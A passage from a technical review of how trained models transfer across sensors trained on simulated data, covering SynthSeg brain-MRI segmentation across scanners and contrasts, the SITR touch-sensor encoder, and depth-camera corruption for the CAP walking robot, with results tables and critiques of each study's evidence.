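The T1 results on other datasets are weaker evidence. SynthSeg leads by only one point on ADNI, and Billot and colleagues list 500 other ADNI scans among the T1 network's training data, so ADNI may not have been new to that network. The reference labels add more doubt. Except in the first and proton-density rows, they came from running FreeSurfer, a long-established brain analysis program, on a T1 scan of the same person. FreeSurfer agrees with manual labels only to a Dice of 0.85 to 0.88, so the team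 treats all scores above 0.85 as equally good. Most of SynthSeg's training maps were also automated, so the score will not reveal any systematic mistakes that the two sets of labels share. SynthSeg's good results on the proton-density scans, which had manual labels, are reassuring, but those scans came from only eight people.

Six CT scans are too few to support a strong conclusion, but a test on hearts adds a little evidence. Billot and colleagues trained a second network on synthetic images made from 13 heart label maps, all from MRI, and it reached a mean Dice of 0.88 on 20 CT scans with manual labels.

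The range of resolutions is also narrower than it sounds, because the team tested seven of the ten only on 1-millimetre scans downsampled by computer, without the slice profile of a real scanner. On such scans, SynthSeg lost 3.8 points between 1-millimetre and 7-millimetre spacing, and SAMSEG lost 7.6.

A smaller experiment with real thick slices is more convincing. It used 100 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, who each had a 1-millimetre T1 scan and a FLAIR scan with 5-millimetre slices. The groups were compared using Cohen's d, the difference between their mean hippocampal volumes divided by the spread within the groups. FreeSurfer gave 1.38 on the T1 scans. SynthSeg gave 1.40 on the T1 scans and 1.24 on the FLAIR scans, where the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices. SAMSEG fell from 1.46 on the T1 scans to 0.53 on the FLAIR scans. Both sets of scans came from the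 same people, so the drop comes from the scans rather than from differences between patients.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the scanner's make. Contrast depends largely on the protocol, and one machine can produce T1, T2 and FLAIR scans in a single session. ADNI contains many scanners, but an average over all of them cannot show whether the model does worse on one than on another.

### Why unrealistic variety won

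Billot and colleagues retrained SynthSeg with one part of the generator changed at a time.

| Change to the generator | Average change in Dice points |
|---|---|
| Slightly tighter brightness ranges (means 10 to 240, spreads 1 to 25) | almost none |
| Much tighter brightness ranges (means 50 to 200, spreads 1 to 15) | −2.1 |
| Retrained for each target resolution | −1.4 |
| Retrained for each target contrast and resolution | −2.6 |
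| No bias field | −3.7 |
| No lesions | −3.9, mainly on ADNI and FLAIR |
| No deformation of the label map | −4.3 |

The fourth row is surprising because its networks did worse than one network trained on everything, even though they trained on images that imitated the contrast and resolution of the test scans.

In the gain example of the previous section, a wider range made the model worse because one reading contained almost no information about the sensor. A brain scan contains a lot of information about its own contrast. A training volume has about four million voxels, while the contrast is only one mean and one spread for each of a few dozen structures. The network can probably work out the contrast from the image, in which case training on a wide range does little harm. This would also explain why slightly tighter ranges did not improve results.

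Random contrast also prevents the network from relying on which tissue is brighter, since grey matter is brighter than white matter in half of all draws. About once in 13 draws, two neighbouring structures get mean intensities within 10 units of each other, so the border between them is faint and the network has to locate it from the surrounding anatomy.

That explains why variety did no harm, but not why imitating the target scans did. Billot and colleagues suggest that random parameters make up for wrong assumptions in the simulator, which treats tissue brightness as a bell curve and gives slices a Gaussian profile. Neither is true of real scans. A generator tuned to one target repeats these errors in every training image, whereas a random one also produces alternatives. They also cite earlier findings that augmenting images beyond what is realistic often helps.

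The experiment tested only a thin kind of realism, however. The tailored versions matched the brightness of each structure but still filled it with random noise around one mean. Adams, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *UltimateSynth*, took the physics more seriously. They measured the relaxation times T1 and T2 at every voxel in healthy volunteers and computed what a scanner would record with given timings. Leaving out proton density, and with a pulse that tips the magnetisation by 90 degrees, the signal is

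signal = |1 − 2·exp(−TI/T1)| · exp(−TE/T2)

where TI is the wait after a pulse that inverts the magnetisation and TE is the delay before the scanner records. Adams and colleagues give typical T1 and T2 values of 850 and 40 milliseconds for white matter, 1,400 and 70 for grey matter, and 3,000 and 300 for fluid. With TI at 2,000 and TE at 5 milliseconds, the signals are 0.71, 0.48 and 0.03, the familiar T1 order. Without the inversion and with TE at 100, they are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.72, which is the T2 order. The three tissues move together because the same two timings govern them all. SynthSeg draws their means independently and spends some of its training on combinations that no scanner produces.

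Adams and colleagues trained a network on 18,000 such images from 30 people and compared it with SynthSeg on 150,000 further synthetic images of eight other people. The estimated volume of a structure varied between contrasts by an average of 3.35% with their network and 16.41% with SynthSeg. The test favored their network because the test images came from the same simulator as its training images. The two systems also differ in ways other than physics. The measured maps preserve real texture within each tissue, the network design is different, and the team cleaned its training labels by majority vote over several FreeSurfer runs.

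Their method also goes beyond realistic images, deliberately including extreme contrasts and some that scanners cannot produce. The two results are consistent if wide ranges help and correct physics within those ranges helps further, although nobody seems to have varied the physics alone.

Variety in anatomy mattered at least as much as variety in the scanner. Training on a single label map gave Dice scores between 0.68 and 0.80, and scores levelled off at about five maps on most datasets. Adding the 1,000 automated maps then raised the score by 4.7 points for the 30 ADNI patients with the largest fluid-filled ventricles. *SIAM* (2026), a successor, also trains on synthetic images and starts from a few high-quality templates. Brains far outside the training anatomy remain a problem, and randomising the contrast does not help with them because the change is in the scene. Adams and colleagues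 show SynthSeg failing visibly on a 17-day-old baby, and *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance* tests whether enlarging infant scans to adult size helps.

### The same heads in different scanners

Paired data is easier to collect in MRI than on the road, because one volunteer can lie in several scanners. In *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) scanned 39 healthy people with two T1-weighted pulse sequences in one session on the same Siemens machine, and tested on 27 of them. Before any correction, whole-brain volume differed between the two scans by 4.22% on average, the hippocampus by 3.55% and the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, by 14.34%. Because the people and the machine were the same, most of these differences probably come from the protocol.

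Lu and colleagues mainly studied another remedy, harmonisation, which converts scans or measurements so that they seem to come from one protocol. The best of their three methods, HACA3, brought the difference below 3% in every region. It had been trained on 21 other datasets and needed only one example image with the target contrast.

Changing the scanner also affects the measured volume. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025) reports measurements from 15 scanning sessions of one volunteer, made with FastSurfer, a network that imitates FreeSurfer. On five consecutive days in one scanner, the left hippocampus measured between 4.42 and 4.44 cubic centimetres. In other scanners at other sites, it ranged from 4.16 to 4.53. The hippocampus cannot have changed that much, so nearly all of the wider range comes from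 the scanners, their protocols and the positioning of the head.

Kondrateva and colleagues tested SynthSeg on 73 scans of one healthy man, taken at several sites over 17 years. Its estimates of the volumes of his deep brain structures varied by 3.1% on average, with peaks of 15 to 20%. Its estimates for areas of the cortex varied by 5%, with outliers above 40%. Some of this variation may be real ageing, since he went from 29 to 46, but the peaks are larger than the 5 to 10% changes that researchers hope to detect in small structures.

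Adams and colleagues come closest to a direct test of scanner make. They used public scans of ten people, each scanned on six scanners from three manufacturers. Across repeated T1 and FLAIR scans of the same person, volumes varied by 7.34% on average with SynthSeg and by 3.42% with their own network. The network's advantage is still large on these real images, but its own developers made the comparison. The percentages also combine variation between the two contrasts with variation between the six scanners, and they measure only consistency, so a program that reported the same volumes for everyone would score 0%.

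Independent references for testing SynthSeg are becoming harder to find because the standard FreeSurfer pipeline now includes SynthSeg, as *Multivariate cortical thickness-cognition covariance supports the criterion validity* describes for version 8.1.0. A study that tests SynthSeg against a recent version of FreeSurfer is therefore partly comparing SynthSeg with itself.

### Hospital archives

Research scans are cleaner than the ones hospitals store. In *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs*, Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2022) ran SynthSeg on more than 10,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital without removing the bad ones. They had reference labels for 500 test scans, from at most 62 people. On visual inspection, 315 of SynthSeg's segmentations were good, 103 had mild errors and 82 had large ones. More than a third therefore had visible faults, which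 is more than one would expect from the average Dice scores in the main test. Failures were most common on scans with a lot of noise or poor contrast between tissues.

The way SynthSeg generates its training images partly explains this. It adds noise before it blurs the slices, and the blur averages out much of that noise, roughly 70% for slices 5 millimetres thick. The network was therefore trained on few scans that were both thick-sliced and noisy, although such scans are common in practice.

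The successor, SynthSeg+, adds noise after the blur and splits the task among three networks. The first finds four broad tissue classes, the second corrects implausible shapes in that rough map, and the third uses the corrected map and the scan to label individual structures. On the 82 worst scans, SynthSeg+ scored 23.5 Dice points higher than SynthSeg. Without the correcting network, the gain was 16.5 points. Billot, Magdamo and colleagues attribute the gain to splitting the task, but they did not test the added noise separately. Unlike SynthSeg, SynthSeg+ also used real scans in training. Its correcting network learned from the mistakes that the first network made on degraded versions of them.

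Another approach is to convert the scan rather than change the segmentation program. The SynthSR network turns thick-slice scans into synthetic 1-millimetre T1 scans. *AI-Based Brain Volumetry Without MPRAGE?* compared real and synthetic T1 scans in 36 healthy people with a median age of 24. Recruitment stopped because early results showed minimal differences in brain volume. Young, healthy people are an easy test, so the study's 170 scans from patients with multiple sclerosis matter more for hospital use.

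### Portable scanners

Ordinary hospital scanners have fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The Hyperfine Swoop, a portable scanner that runs from a wall socket, has a field of 0.064 tesla. A weaker field gives a much weaker signal and changes the contrast, because the T1 relaxation time becomes shorter while T2 hardly changes. Adjusting the scan timings cannot fully reproduce a 3-tesla image.

In *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2025) scanned 23 healthy adults on two identical Swoop scanners and one 3-tesla scanner, then segmented all the scans with SynthSeg+. The Dice overlaps below are medians across 98 structures.

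| Portable scans used | Between the two portable scanners | Portable against 3 tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Three T2 scans in different directions, combined | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| One T2 scan with 5 mm axial slices | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three T1 scans in different directions, combined | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Two units of the same portable scanner agreed better with each other than with the 3-tesla machine. Much of the disagreement was systematic. With the combined T2 scans, fluid volume was 24.6% higher and white matter volume 4.4% lower than on the 3-tesla scans, but the correlation between portable and 3-tesla volumes across people had a median of 0.94. A clinic could therefore more safely use a portable scanner to follow one patient over time than to compare that patient with norms from 3-tesla scans. Váša and colleagues suspect that large voxels, which mix fluid with tissue, cause much of the error. The reference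 volumes came from SynthSeg+ on the 3-tesla scans, not from manual labels. Some scans were imperfectly aligned, and Hyperfine is among the affiliations listed on the paper.

Two 2026 papers report worse results. *PhyMRI-SR* reports that noise prevented SynthSeg from producing complete and reliable segmentations at 0.064 tesla, and it trains a separate network for those scans. In *UniField++*, the first version of SynthSeg reached a Dice score of only 0.57 on raw portable scans, measured against its own output on 3-tesla scans of the same people. The score rose to 0.80 after a network converted the portable scans into synthetic 3-tesla ones.

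The conflict with Váša and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They used SynthSeg+, which its developers built for noisy scans, and their best result needed three scans per person. With T1 scans or a single thick-slice T2 scan, their overlap was about 0.6, close to the 0.57 in *UniField++*. The conversion network also learned to convert portable scans to 3-tesla scans, so the 0.80 is not a zero-shot result for the whole system.

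## Touch sensors: one hundred simulated designs, seven real sensors

A GelSight touch sensor is a small camera pointed at the back of a soft gel pad. The front of the pad has a reflective coating, and coloured lights shine on it from several sides. When a screw presses into the gel, the coating bends around it, and each patch of coating takes on more of the colour of the light it now faces. The camera therefore records slopes as colours, and adding up the slopes across the image gives the height of the surface.

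To find out which colour means which slope, engineers press a ball of known radius R onto the pad. At a distance r from the centre of the contact, the ball's surface has

slope = r / √(R² − r²)

One millimetre from the centre of a ball 4 millimetres across, the slope is 0.58, or 30 degrees. The engineers record how the colour changes there and at other points to build a look-up table. The table is valid for only one sensor. A second unit may have a brighter red light, a shinier coating or a stiffer gel, so the same screw would give a different picture. Sensors of different designs also place the lights and the camera differently.

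A brain scan shows enough tissue for a network to work out the scan's contrast. A single touch may cover a small part of the pad and show only a few slopes, so it probably reveals less about the sensor. *Sensor-Invariant Tactile Representation* (Gupta, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its network, SITR, the calibration presses as an extra input, like the known force in the gain example.

### A million simulated touches

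Gupta and colleagues trained SITR's encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers, only on simulated touches. They built a simulator that traces light rays through a GelSight-like sensor and used it to create 100 sensor designs. The designs differ in the lights' shape, placement, colour and angle (5 to 30 degrees), the gel's stiffness and shininess, the camera's field of view (40 to 90 degrees) and the sensing area (4 to 16 square centimetres).

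The team then pressed three-dimensional models of 50 household objects into the gel at random sizes, angles and positions, producing 10,000 contacts. The simulator rendered every contact on all 100 designs, so the dataset contains a million images, paired by contact.

Each design also has 18 calibration images. They show a 4-millimetre ball and the corner of a cube, each pressed at nine points in a rough three-by-three grid. The cube shows how the gel bends around edges, which the ball lacks. Gupta and colleagues varied the positions slightly in the simulator so that users of real sensors would not have to place the objects exactly.

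The encoder is a transformer, a network that cuts its input into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. The program stacks the 18 calibration images before cutting them up, so each calibration patch holds one region's response to all 18 presses. The network can then compare a colour in the new touch with the colours that known shapes produced at the same place. Gupta and colleagues also subtract an image of the untouched pad from every picture, so a new sensor needs that blank image as well as the 18 calibration presses.

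The encoder has two training targets. One is the normal map, which gives the direction the surface faces at each pixel. For a surface of height h, it is

n = (−∂h/∂x, −∂h/∂y, 1) / √(1 + (∂h/∂x)² + (∂h/∂y)²)

The simulator provides the exact normal map, which does not depend on the colour of the lights. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true maps.

The other target is contrastive. In each training batch, every contact appears twice, as recorded by two different simulated sensors. The encoder summarises each image i as a vector zᵢ. If p is the other image of the same contact, the loss for image i is

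−log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ], summed over every other image a in the batch

The loss is small when zᵢ is much more similar to z_p than to the vectors of other contacts. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. At the chosen value of 0.07, raising the similarity of a pair by 0.1 multiplies its term by about four. The loss rewards similarity only between images of the same contact, so matching two images by their sensor's colours does not reduce it.

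### Testing on real sensors

For the real test, Gupta and colleagues froze the encoder and added a small network, called a head, to turn its output into an answer. They trained the head on labelled touches from one real sensor and tested it on the others. The result is a transfer matrix, a table of scores with training sensors as rows and test sensors as columns. If Aᵢⱼ is the score after training on sensor i and testing on sensor j, the average over n sensors is

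transfer score = (1 / n(n−1)) Σ Aᵢⱼ, for all i ≠ j

The seven sensors were tested in two overlapping groups of four, so each average covers 12 pairs. One group was four GelSight Minis with the same layout of lights and camera but different gel pads, some of them modified in the laboratory. The other had four different designs: one of the Minis, a GelSight Wedge, a GelSight Hex and a DIGIT, which is a compact, low-cost sensor from another family.

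The first task was to recognise which of 16 objects was touching the sensor, from 1,000 images of each object on each sensor. The second was to estimate how far an object had moved between two touches. A converted 3D printer pressed six shapes onto the sensors of different designs and recorded the true positions.

| Model | Accuracy, four Minis | Accuracy, four designs | Accuracy, same sensor | Position error, four designs |
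|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no earlier training | 36.9% | 24.0% | 96.8% | 1.63 mm |
| Large transformer, first trained on photographs | 78.4% | 54.3% | 99.4% | 1.49 mm |
| Simulated touches, trained to fill in hidden patches | 45.8% | 26.5% | – | 1.13 mm |
| Simulated touches, trained to compress and restore images | 59.4% | 31.0% | – | 1.18 mm |
| SITR | 90.2% | 81.9% | 99.7% | 0.80 mm |

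Recognising objects is nearly trivial when the sensor stays the same, and every model in the table with a same-sensor score gets at least 96% right. On a different sensor design, SITR misidentifies the object in about one in five or six touches, compared with one in 360 on the same sensor. The best baseline has three times as many parameters as SITR but is wrong almost half the time on a different design.

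All the models had a position error of about 0.5 millimetres even without a change of sensor, which Gupta and colleagues suspect comes partly from their measurements. Changing the sensor design added 0.29 millimetres to SITR's error and 0.99 millimetres to the large transformer's. The program resizes every image to the same number of pixels, so a 1-millimetre movement covers twice as many pixels on a pad 2 centimetres wide as on one 4 centimetres wide. The calibration images also show this scale, because they include a ball of known size.

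The networks in the third and fourth rows trained on the same simulated touches as SITR, yet recognised objects less well than a network first trained on photographs. A network that has to redraw a touch image must retain information about the lights and coating, since they determine the colours, whereas SITR's target, the normal map, leaves them out. So the variety in the simulator seems to have helped mainly because SITR was trained to produce an output that doesn't depend on it.

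SITR's transfer is zero-shot with calibration readings, but the test sensors were not strictly unseen by this reference's definition. Gupta and colleagues compared several temperatures on the real sensors before choosing one, and they tried several heads for each model and reported the best. This probably had only a modest effect on the main result, because they kept a temperature of 0.07 although 0.03 did better across designs. They also corrected the Wedge's images for geometric distortion before giving them to the network, and some other new sensors might need the same step.

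### What calibration and the contrastive loss added

Gupta and colleagues retrained SITR with fewer calibration images. Using 18 images instead of none raised accuracy across designs by more than 20%. Depending on whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain, the version without calibration scored between about 60% and 68%, which is still better than the best baseline. The simulated training therefore seems to account for part of the improvement even without calibration.

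The choice of reference objects mattered more than the number of presses. When the network already had presses of a ball at four corners, adding a cube at the same corners helped more than pressing the ball at five more points. More ball presses mostly repeat information the network already has about slopes, whereas the cube adds information about edges.

Removing one training target at a time gave similar results. In a separate classification comparison, the normal map alone gave 84.2%, the contrastive loss alone gave 78.9%, and the two together gave 91.4%. The contrastive loss made almost no difference to position error, probably because it trains a single summary of each touch, which is more useful for naming an object than for measuring a shift of half a millimetre.

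### DIGIT and the limits of coverage

SITR transferred less well to and from DIGIT than between the other sensors. A difference in design alone doesn't explain this, since accuracy between the Wedge and the Mini averaged 90.8%, as good as between two Minis. The other ten pairs in the mixed group must therefore average about 80%, and six of them involve DIGIT.

Gupta and colleagues blame DIGIT's optical design, which they say differs from the GelSight designs in their simulated data. Yet DIGIT was one of six real sensors they compared when deciding what the simulator should vary. Including DIGIT in that comparison evidently did not ensure that the training data would contain anything close to it.

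One reason may be that Gupta and colleagues' 100 designs cover too few combinations of the eight properties the simulator varies. Even two settings per property would give 256 combinations, so DIGIT could lie inside every property's range and still be far from all 100 designs. It may also have some optical feature that the simulator does not model. Accuracy was close to 100% when training and testing used the same sensor, with very little spread between sensors, so DIGIT's images do contain enough information for the task.

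Another experiment suggests that coverage was incomplete. Gupta and colleagues varied the number of simulated designs and the number of contacts rendered on each, then measured accuracy across the four real designs.

| Simulated designs | 1,000 contacts | 5,000 contacts | 10,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 55.9% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| 100 | 62.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% |

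Accuracy was still rising at 100 designs, but variety in the scene (here, the contacts) mattered about as much as variety in the sensor, as with the label maps for brain scans. With 100,000 images in total, 10 designs and 10,000 contacts did about as well (61.4%) as 100 designs and 1,000 contacts (62.9%). With 500,000 images, more contacts and fewer designs did slightly better.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Optical Tactile Sensing* (Ding, Lepora and Johns, 2020), an earlier study, varied the width of the randomisation ranges instead. It used a TacTip, a soft dome with rows of pins on its inner surface and a camera that films the pins moving when the dome touches something. The team simulated how the dome deforms and randomised three parameters that control how strongly a contact pushes the surface in, how strongly the surface springs back and how quickly the motion dies down. They then trained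 a network on the simulated pin positions and tested it on locating contacts with a real TacTip.

| Randomisation range | Position error on an edge | Position error on a pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 mm | 1.02 mm |
| ±20% | 1.21 mm | 0.73 mm |
| ±40% | 0.45 mm | 1.14 mm |
| ±60% | 0.80 mm | 1.29 mm |

Some randomisation beat none on both tasks, but the best amount differed between them, and the errors did not change smoothly with the range. Each figure comes from 100 taps, so some of the irregularity may be chance. Ding and colleagues randomised the mechanics of one type of sensor but not its optics. They reduced the effect of the camera by using the pins' positions relative to the central pin, divided by their average distance from it. This removes differences in scale, and image brightness does not matter as long as the software can find the pins.

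### One design, five fingertips

Even sensors built to the same design differ enough to cause problems for trained networks. Ford, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train your Tactile Model*, pressed five TacTip fingertips from one robot hand against a flat surface and trained networks to estimate the depth, tilt and force of each contact. They left each fingertip out of training in turn and tested the networks on it. They compared a transformer called TacViT with a small convolutional network, an older type that builds up its answer from local image features.

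The convolutional network's average error in tilt about one axis was 0.96 degrees on fingertips included in training and 5.77 degrees on the one left out. TacViT's average error rose from 1.65 to 2.71 degrees, slightly above the 2.5 degrees that Ford and colleagues consider acceptable. Four fingertips had errors below 2 degrees and the fifth had an error of 6.9 degrees, so without retraining, TacViT would be accurate enough on only four of a robot hand's five fingers.

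Ford and colleagues attribute TacViT's advantage over the convolutional network to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. But unlike the convolutional network, TacViT had also been pretrained on a large collection of photographs. In Gupta and colleagues' test on the four Minis, the same kind of transformer reached 36.9% without such pretraining and 73.2% with it, so pretraining may explain much of TacViT's advantage.

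Models may also memorise the quirks of individual sensor units. The model in *FlowTouch* (2026), which predicts touch images, did worse on DIGIT units that were absent from its training data. The team suspects memorisation is the cause, but also notes that DIGIT images contain more artefacts than GelSight ones.

### Sensor-specific encoders and paired touches

A different approach is to give each type of sensor its own encoder. *Transferable Tactile Transformers for Representation Learning Across Diverse Sensors and Tasks* (2024) introduced T3, which feeds the encoders' outputs into a shared network trained on 3 million images from 13 sensors. A new sensor has no encoder, so the T3 team used the GelSight Wedge's encoder for the finger-shaped GelSight Svelte and the GelSight Mini's encoder for the dome-shaped DenseTact 2.0. Object recognition was barely better than guessing. Estimates of an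 object's position and orientation were much better than always answering with the dataset's average, and on the Svelte, training on 2,000 examples from that sensor hardly improved them. On DenseTact, the same training cut the position error by 5.5 millimetres.

Gupta and colleagues found that T3 reached only 38.7% across the four Minis. They point out that its encoders were trained on gels with printed markers, while the test pads had none, so the score may be an unfair measure of T3.

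*AnyTouch* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one encoder for all sensors and adds a sensor label to the input. Training sometimes replaces this label with a universal one, which the model can later use for a sensor it was not trained on. The team also collected real paired touches by pressing four sensors onto the same spots. This meant physically aligning the sensors, which SITR's simulator avoided. A motorised platform aligned them precisely but was so slow that it produced only 30 sets, and pressing by hand gave another 151.

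Paired touches can also train a network to translate one sensor's images into another's, much as harmonisation converts brain scans. *Cross-Sensor Touch Generation* (Rodriguez, Dou and colleagues, 2025) translates directly using pairs, or without pairs by first converting the touch into a depth map. The review *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) points out that such pairwise methods scale poorly as the number of sensors grows, whereas SITR covers more sensors but requires calibration.

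SITR needs an image, which rules out many touch sensors. *UniForce* (2026) tests how well force estimates transfer between the GelSight, the TacTip and uSkin, which has a much lower resolution. When transferred from the TacTip to the GelSight, the estimates explained 83% of the variation in pressing force and 62% to 77% in the two sideways forces. Transfer from uSkin was weaker, which *UniForce* attributes to the detail missing from uSkin's signal.

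### From recognising objects to using them

Recognising an object by touch is easier than doing something with it. In *AnyTouch 2*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to insert a USB plug with one touch sensor, then swapped in another. Success fell from 35% to 15% when a GelSight Mini replaced the DIGIT used in training, and from 30% to 15% when a DIGIT replaced the Mini. With T3 as the encoder, success was 5% after either swap. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts each, so 15% would be three successes. Neither sensor was new to AnyTouch 2, whose earlier training included data from both. Replacing only the gel pad on the Mini made almost no difference.

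Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FTP-1*, report better results on what they call unseen sensors. They trained a robot control model on about 3,000 hours of data from 21 touch sensors, then moved it to two others. Average success on three tasks was 46.6%, against 15.0% for the same architecture without that training. However, the team trained a new encoder for each new sensor on 50 to 100 demonstrations per task recorded with that sensor, which counts under this report's definitions as adaptation with labelled data from the target sensor. The earlier training also covered the parts of the model that handle vision and movement, so the comparison with the 15.0% baseline does not by itself isolate the gain from touch.

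## Depth and event cameras: simulating noise, faults and settings

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, and robots use it to find steps to climb and objects to grasp. One common type, active stereo, has two infrared cameras a few centimetres apart and a projector that throws a pattern onto the scene. Software finds each small patch of the left image in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. This shift, the disparity d, gives the distance:

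Z = f·b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. A matching error of σ_d pixels becomes a distance error of about

σ_Z = Z²·σ_d / (f·b)

The depth error caused by a given matching error grows with the square of distance. With a focal length of 400 pixels and a baseline of 5 centimetres, a matching error of 0.1 pixels causes a depth error of 5 millimetres at 1 metre and 20 millimetres at 2 metres. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) builds this relationship into a simulator, which its team calibrated with two real cameras.

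Matching can also fail completely, leaving a pixel with no distance, called a hole. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) reports that the RealSense D435i cameras on a four-legged robot produce holes around the edges of objects, on some surfaces, very close to the camera and along one side of the image. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes holes to shiny materials such as metal, and wrong distances to transparent or translucent ones such as glass. A covered lens or a dropped connection can remove whole frames.

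Cameras differ in their mix of these faults. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) fits a noise model to measurements from two real cameras. At a robot's typical working distance, the noise model predicts 0.19 millimetres of noise and 16.4% holes for a camera on the wrist, compared with 2.86 millimetres and 2.1% for a RealSense D435 viewing from the side. Part of the difference in noise may come from distance, since a camera four times nearer has one-sixteenth of the noise under the square law. A perception model that copes well with noise may still do badly on a camera with many holes.

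### A walking robot with a corrupted view

*CAP* (2026) trains a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a depth camera on its front. The training takes place entirely in simulation, on stairs, raised platforms, gaps and hurdles. *CAP* corrupts the simulated depth images in five ways, with three profiles of increasing strength.

| Corruption | Nominal | Degraded | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
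| Random noise on every pixel (relative strength) | 1 to 5 | 5 to 40 | 5 to 40 |
| Scattered invalid pixels | 1–2% of pixels | 10–60% | 10–60% |
| Rectangular patches with false distances, up to six per frame | 5–10% chance each | 15–30% | 15–30% |
| Hidden strip along one border of the image | 1–5% chance | 5–30% | 15–40% |
| Whole frames lost | never | 5–40% of the time | 20–100% |

Some of these faults persist. A hidden strip in the Degraded profile lasts 15 to 40 frames (1.5 to 4 seconds), and sometimes the whole run. Lost frames come in one unbroken stretch.

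Each simulated robot also has a severity level from 0 to 10, which sets how strong all five corruptions are within their ranges. The level rises when the robot often succeeds and falls when it often fails, much as automatic domain randomisation widens its ranges. On platforms, gaps and hurdles, the program never uses the Severe profile and limits lost frames to 5% of the time, because a robot that cannot see a gap cannot learn where to jump.

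The simulator also varies the camera's geometry. It moves the camera by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, tilts it up or down by up to 2 degrees and turns it by up to 1 degree about the other two axes. The horizontal focal length varies between 0.9 and 1.15 times its standard value, the vertical one between 0.85 and 1.1, and the image centre shifts by up to 5%. A 2-degree tilt shifts the apparent height of ground 2 metres away by about 7 centimetres, which is about 30% of the height of the tallest simulated stair steps (23 centimetres).

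The corruptions are crude. The noise does not grow with the square of distance, and the holes do not depend on materials. *CAP* describes the hidden strip as imitating missing depth at the outlines of objects, but the program masks a strip at the border of the image. Because one severity level controls all the corruptions, few cameras in training have little noise and many holes, as the wrist camera above does.

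The controller has two branches. One reads the depth image ten times a second and keeps a memory of earlier frames. It is trained to remove the corruption by reconstructing the clean depth image that a level camera would record. The other branch reads only the robot's joints and body motion, 50 times a second. During training, the program sometimes replaces the depth branch's output with zeros, noise or the output for a different robot, which discourages the controller from relying too much on that branch.

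For the test, the developers simulated 4,096 robots with each of three random seeds. "Corrupted" here means the upper part of the Degraded profile.

| Controller | Success, clean depth | Success, corrupted depth |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| CAP without the corruption schedule | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| PIE, which reconstructs a height map | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Hiking, which reconstructs nothing | 91.3% | 47.6% |
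| Switch between a seeing and a blind mode | 93.6% | 20.1% |

The corruption schedule raised performance on corrupted depth images by 8.7 points without lowering it on clean ones. A badly corrupted depth image is easy to recognise, so the controller can adjust how much it relies on it. In the gain example, the model could barely infer the gain from one reading, so randomisation made it worse on the standard sensor.

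But training on corrupted images was not enough by itself. PIE and Hiking trained with the same schedule, and Hiking still failed in more than half of its runs. A training target free of the sensor's faults probably helped, as with SITR's normal maps, although the three controllers also differ in other ways.

The switching controller was at a disadvantage because it had trained with only mild noise. The developers therefore trained a second version with the full noise schedule and tuned the threshold for switching to its blind mode. The highest threshold they tried worked best, and the controller then used the blind mode less than 1% of the time, so partly corrupted depth was evidently still worth using. This version reached 86.3% under heavy corruption, against 97.6% for CAP, on a slightly larger set of terrains.

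All these tests used the same five kinds of fault as the training, so the real-robot trials are more informative about faults that the simulator lacks. The developers put the controller on a G1 robot with one RealSense D435i camera, without further training. With a clear view, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, five on each of four courses. With the lens partly covered, it succeeded in 19 of 20. With the lens fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 attempts on the other courses. It also walked through camera flashes and outdoor vegetation, which disturb the depth image in ways the simulator did not reproduce.

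This is good evidence of transfer from simulation, but tests on one camera cannot show robustness across hardware. Covering the lens changes the state of that camera and gives little evidence about a different model with different noise and holes. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence of reliability, since a controller that succeeds 55% of the time would do this about one time in 20. *CAP* warns that a large shift in the camera's mounting could still mislead the controller.

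### When errors change the next image

A walking robot that misjudges a step puts its foot in the wrong place, which tilts its body and changes what its camera records next. Mislabeling a brain scan, by contrast, doesn't affect the next scan. In closed-loop control like the robot's, the timing of errors matters as well as their size.

Suppose a robot walks along a narrow platform, at a distance x from the centre line. At each step it measures x with an error e and corrects a fraction k of what it measured:

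x_new = x − k·(x + e)

If the robot corrects a fifth of its measured distance from the centre at each step (k = 0.2), measurement errors that are independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, largely cancel, and its position varies by only about 1 centimetre. If the error is always 3 centimetres in the same direction, the robot ends up walking 3 centimetres off centre. If the camera freezes when the robot is 10 centimetres off centre, the robot keeps moving 2 centimetres per step in the same direction, because the image still shows it 10 centimetres off. It reaches the centre after five steps, is 10 centimetres off on the other side after ten, and keeps going.

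A simulator that draws new faults for every frame would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuRIO*, tested whether simulating lasting faults helps. Their network estimates the relative positions of robots in a team from camera bearings, radio distance measurements and motion sensors. In training, the camera bearings could disappear for a few seconds or as long as a minute. On 24 real recordings of teams with up to ten devices, the position error was 14.1 centimetres. It rose to 23.7 centimetres when the simulated faults were independent from frame to frame, and to 20.4 when the simulator never removed camera bearings.

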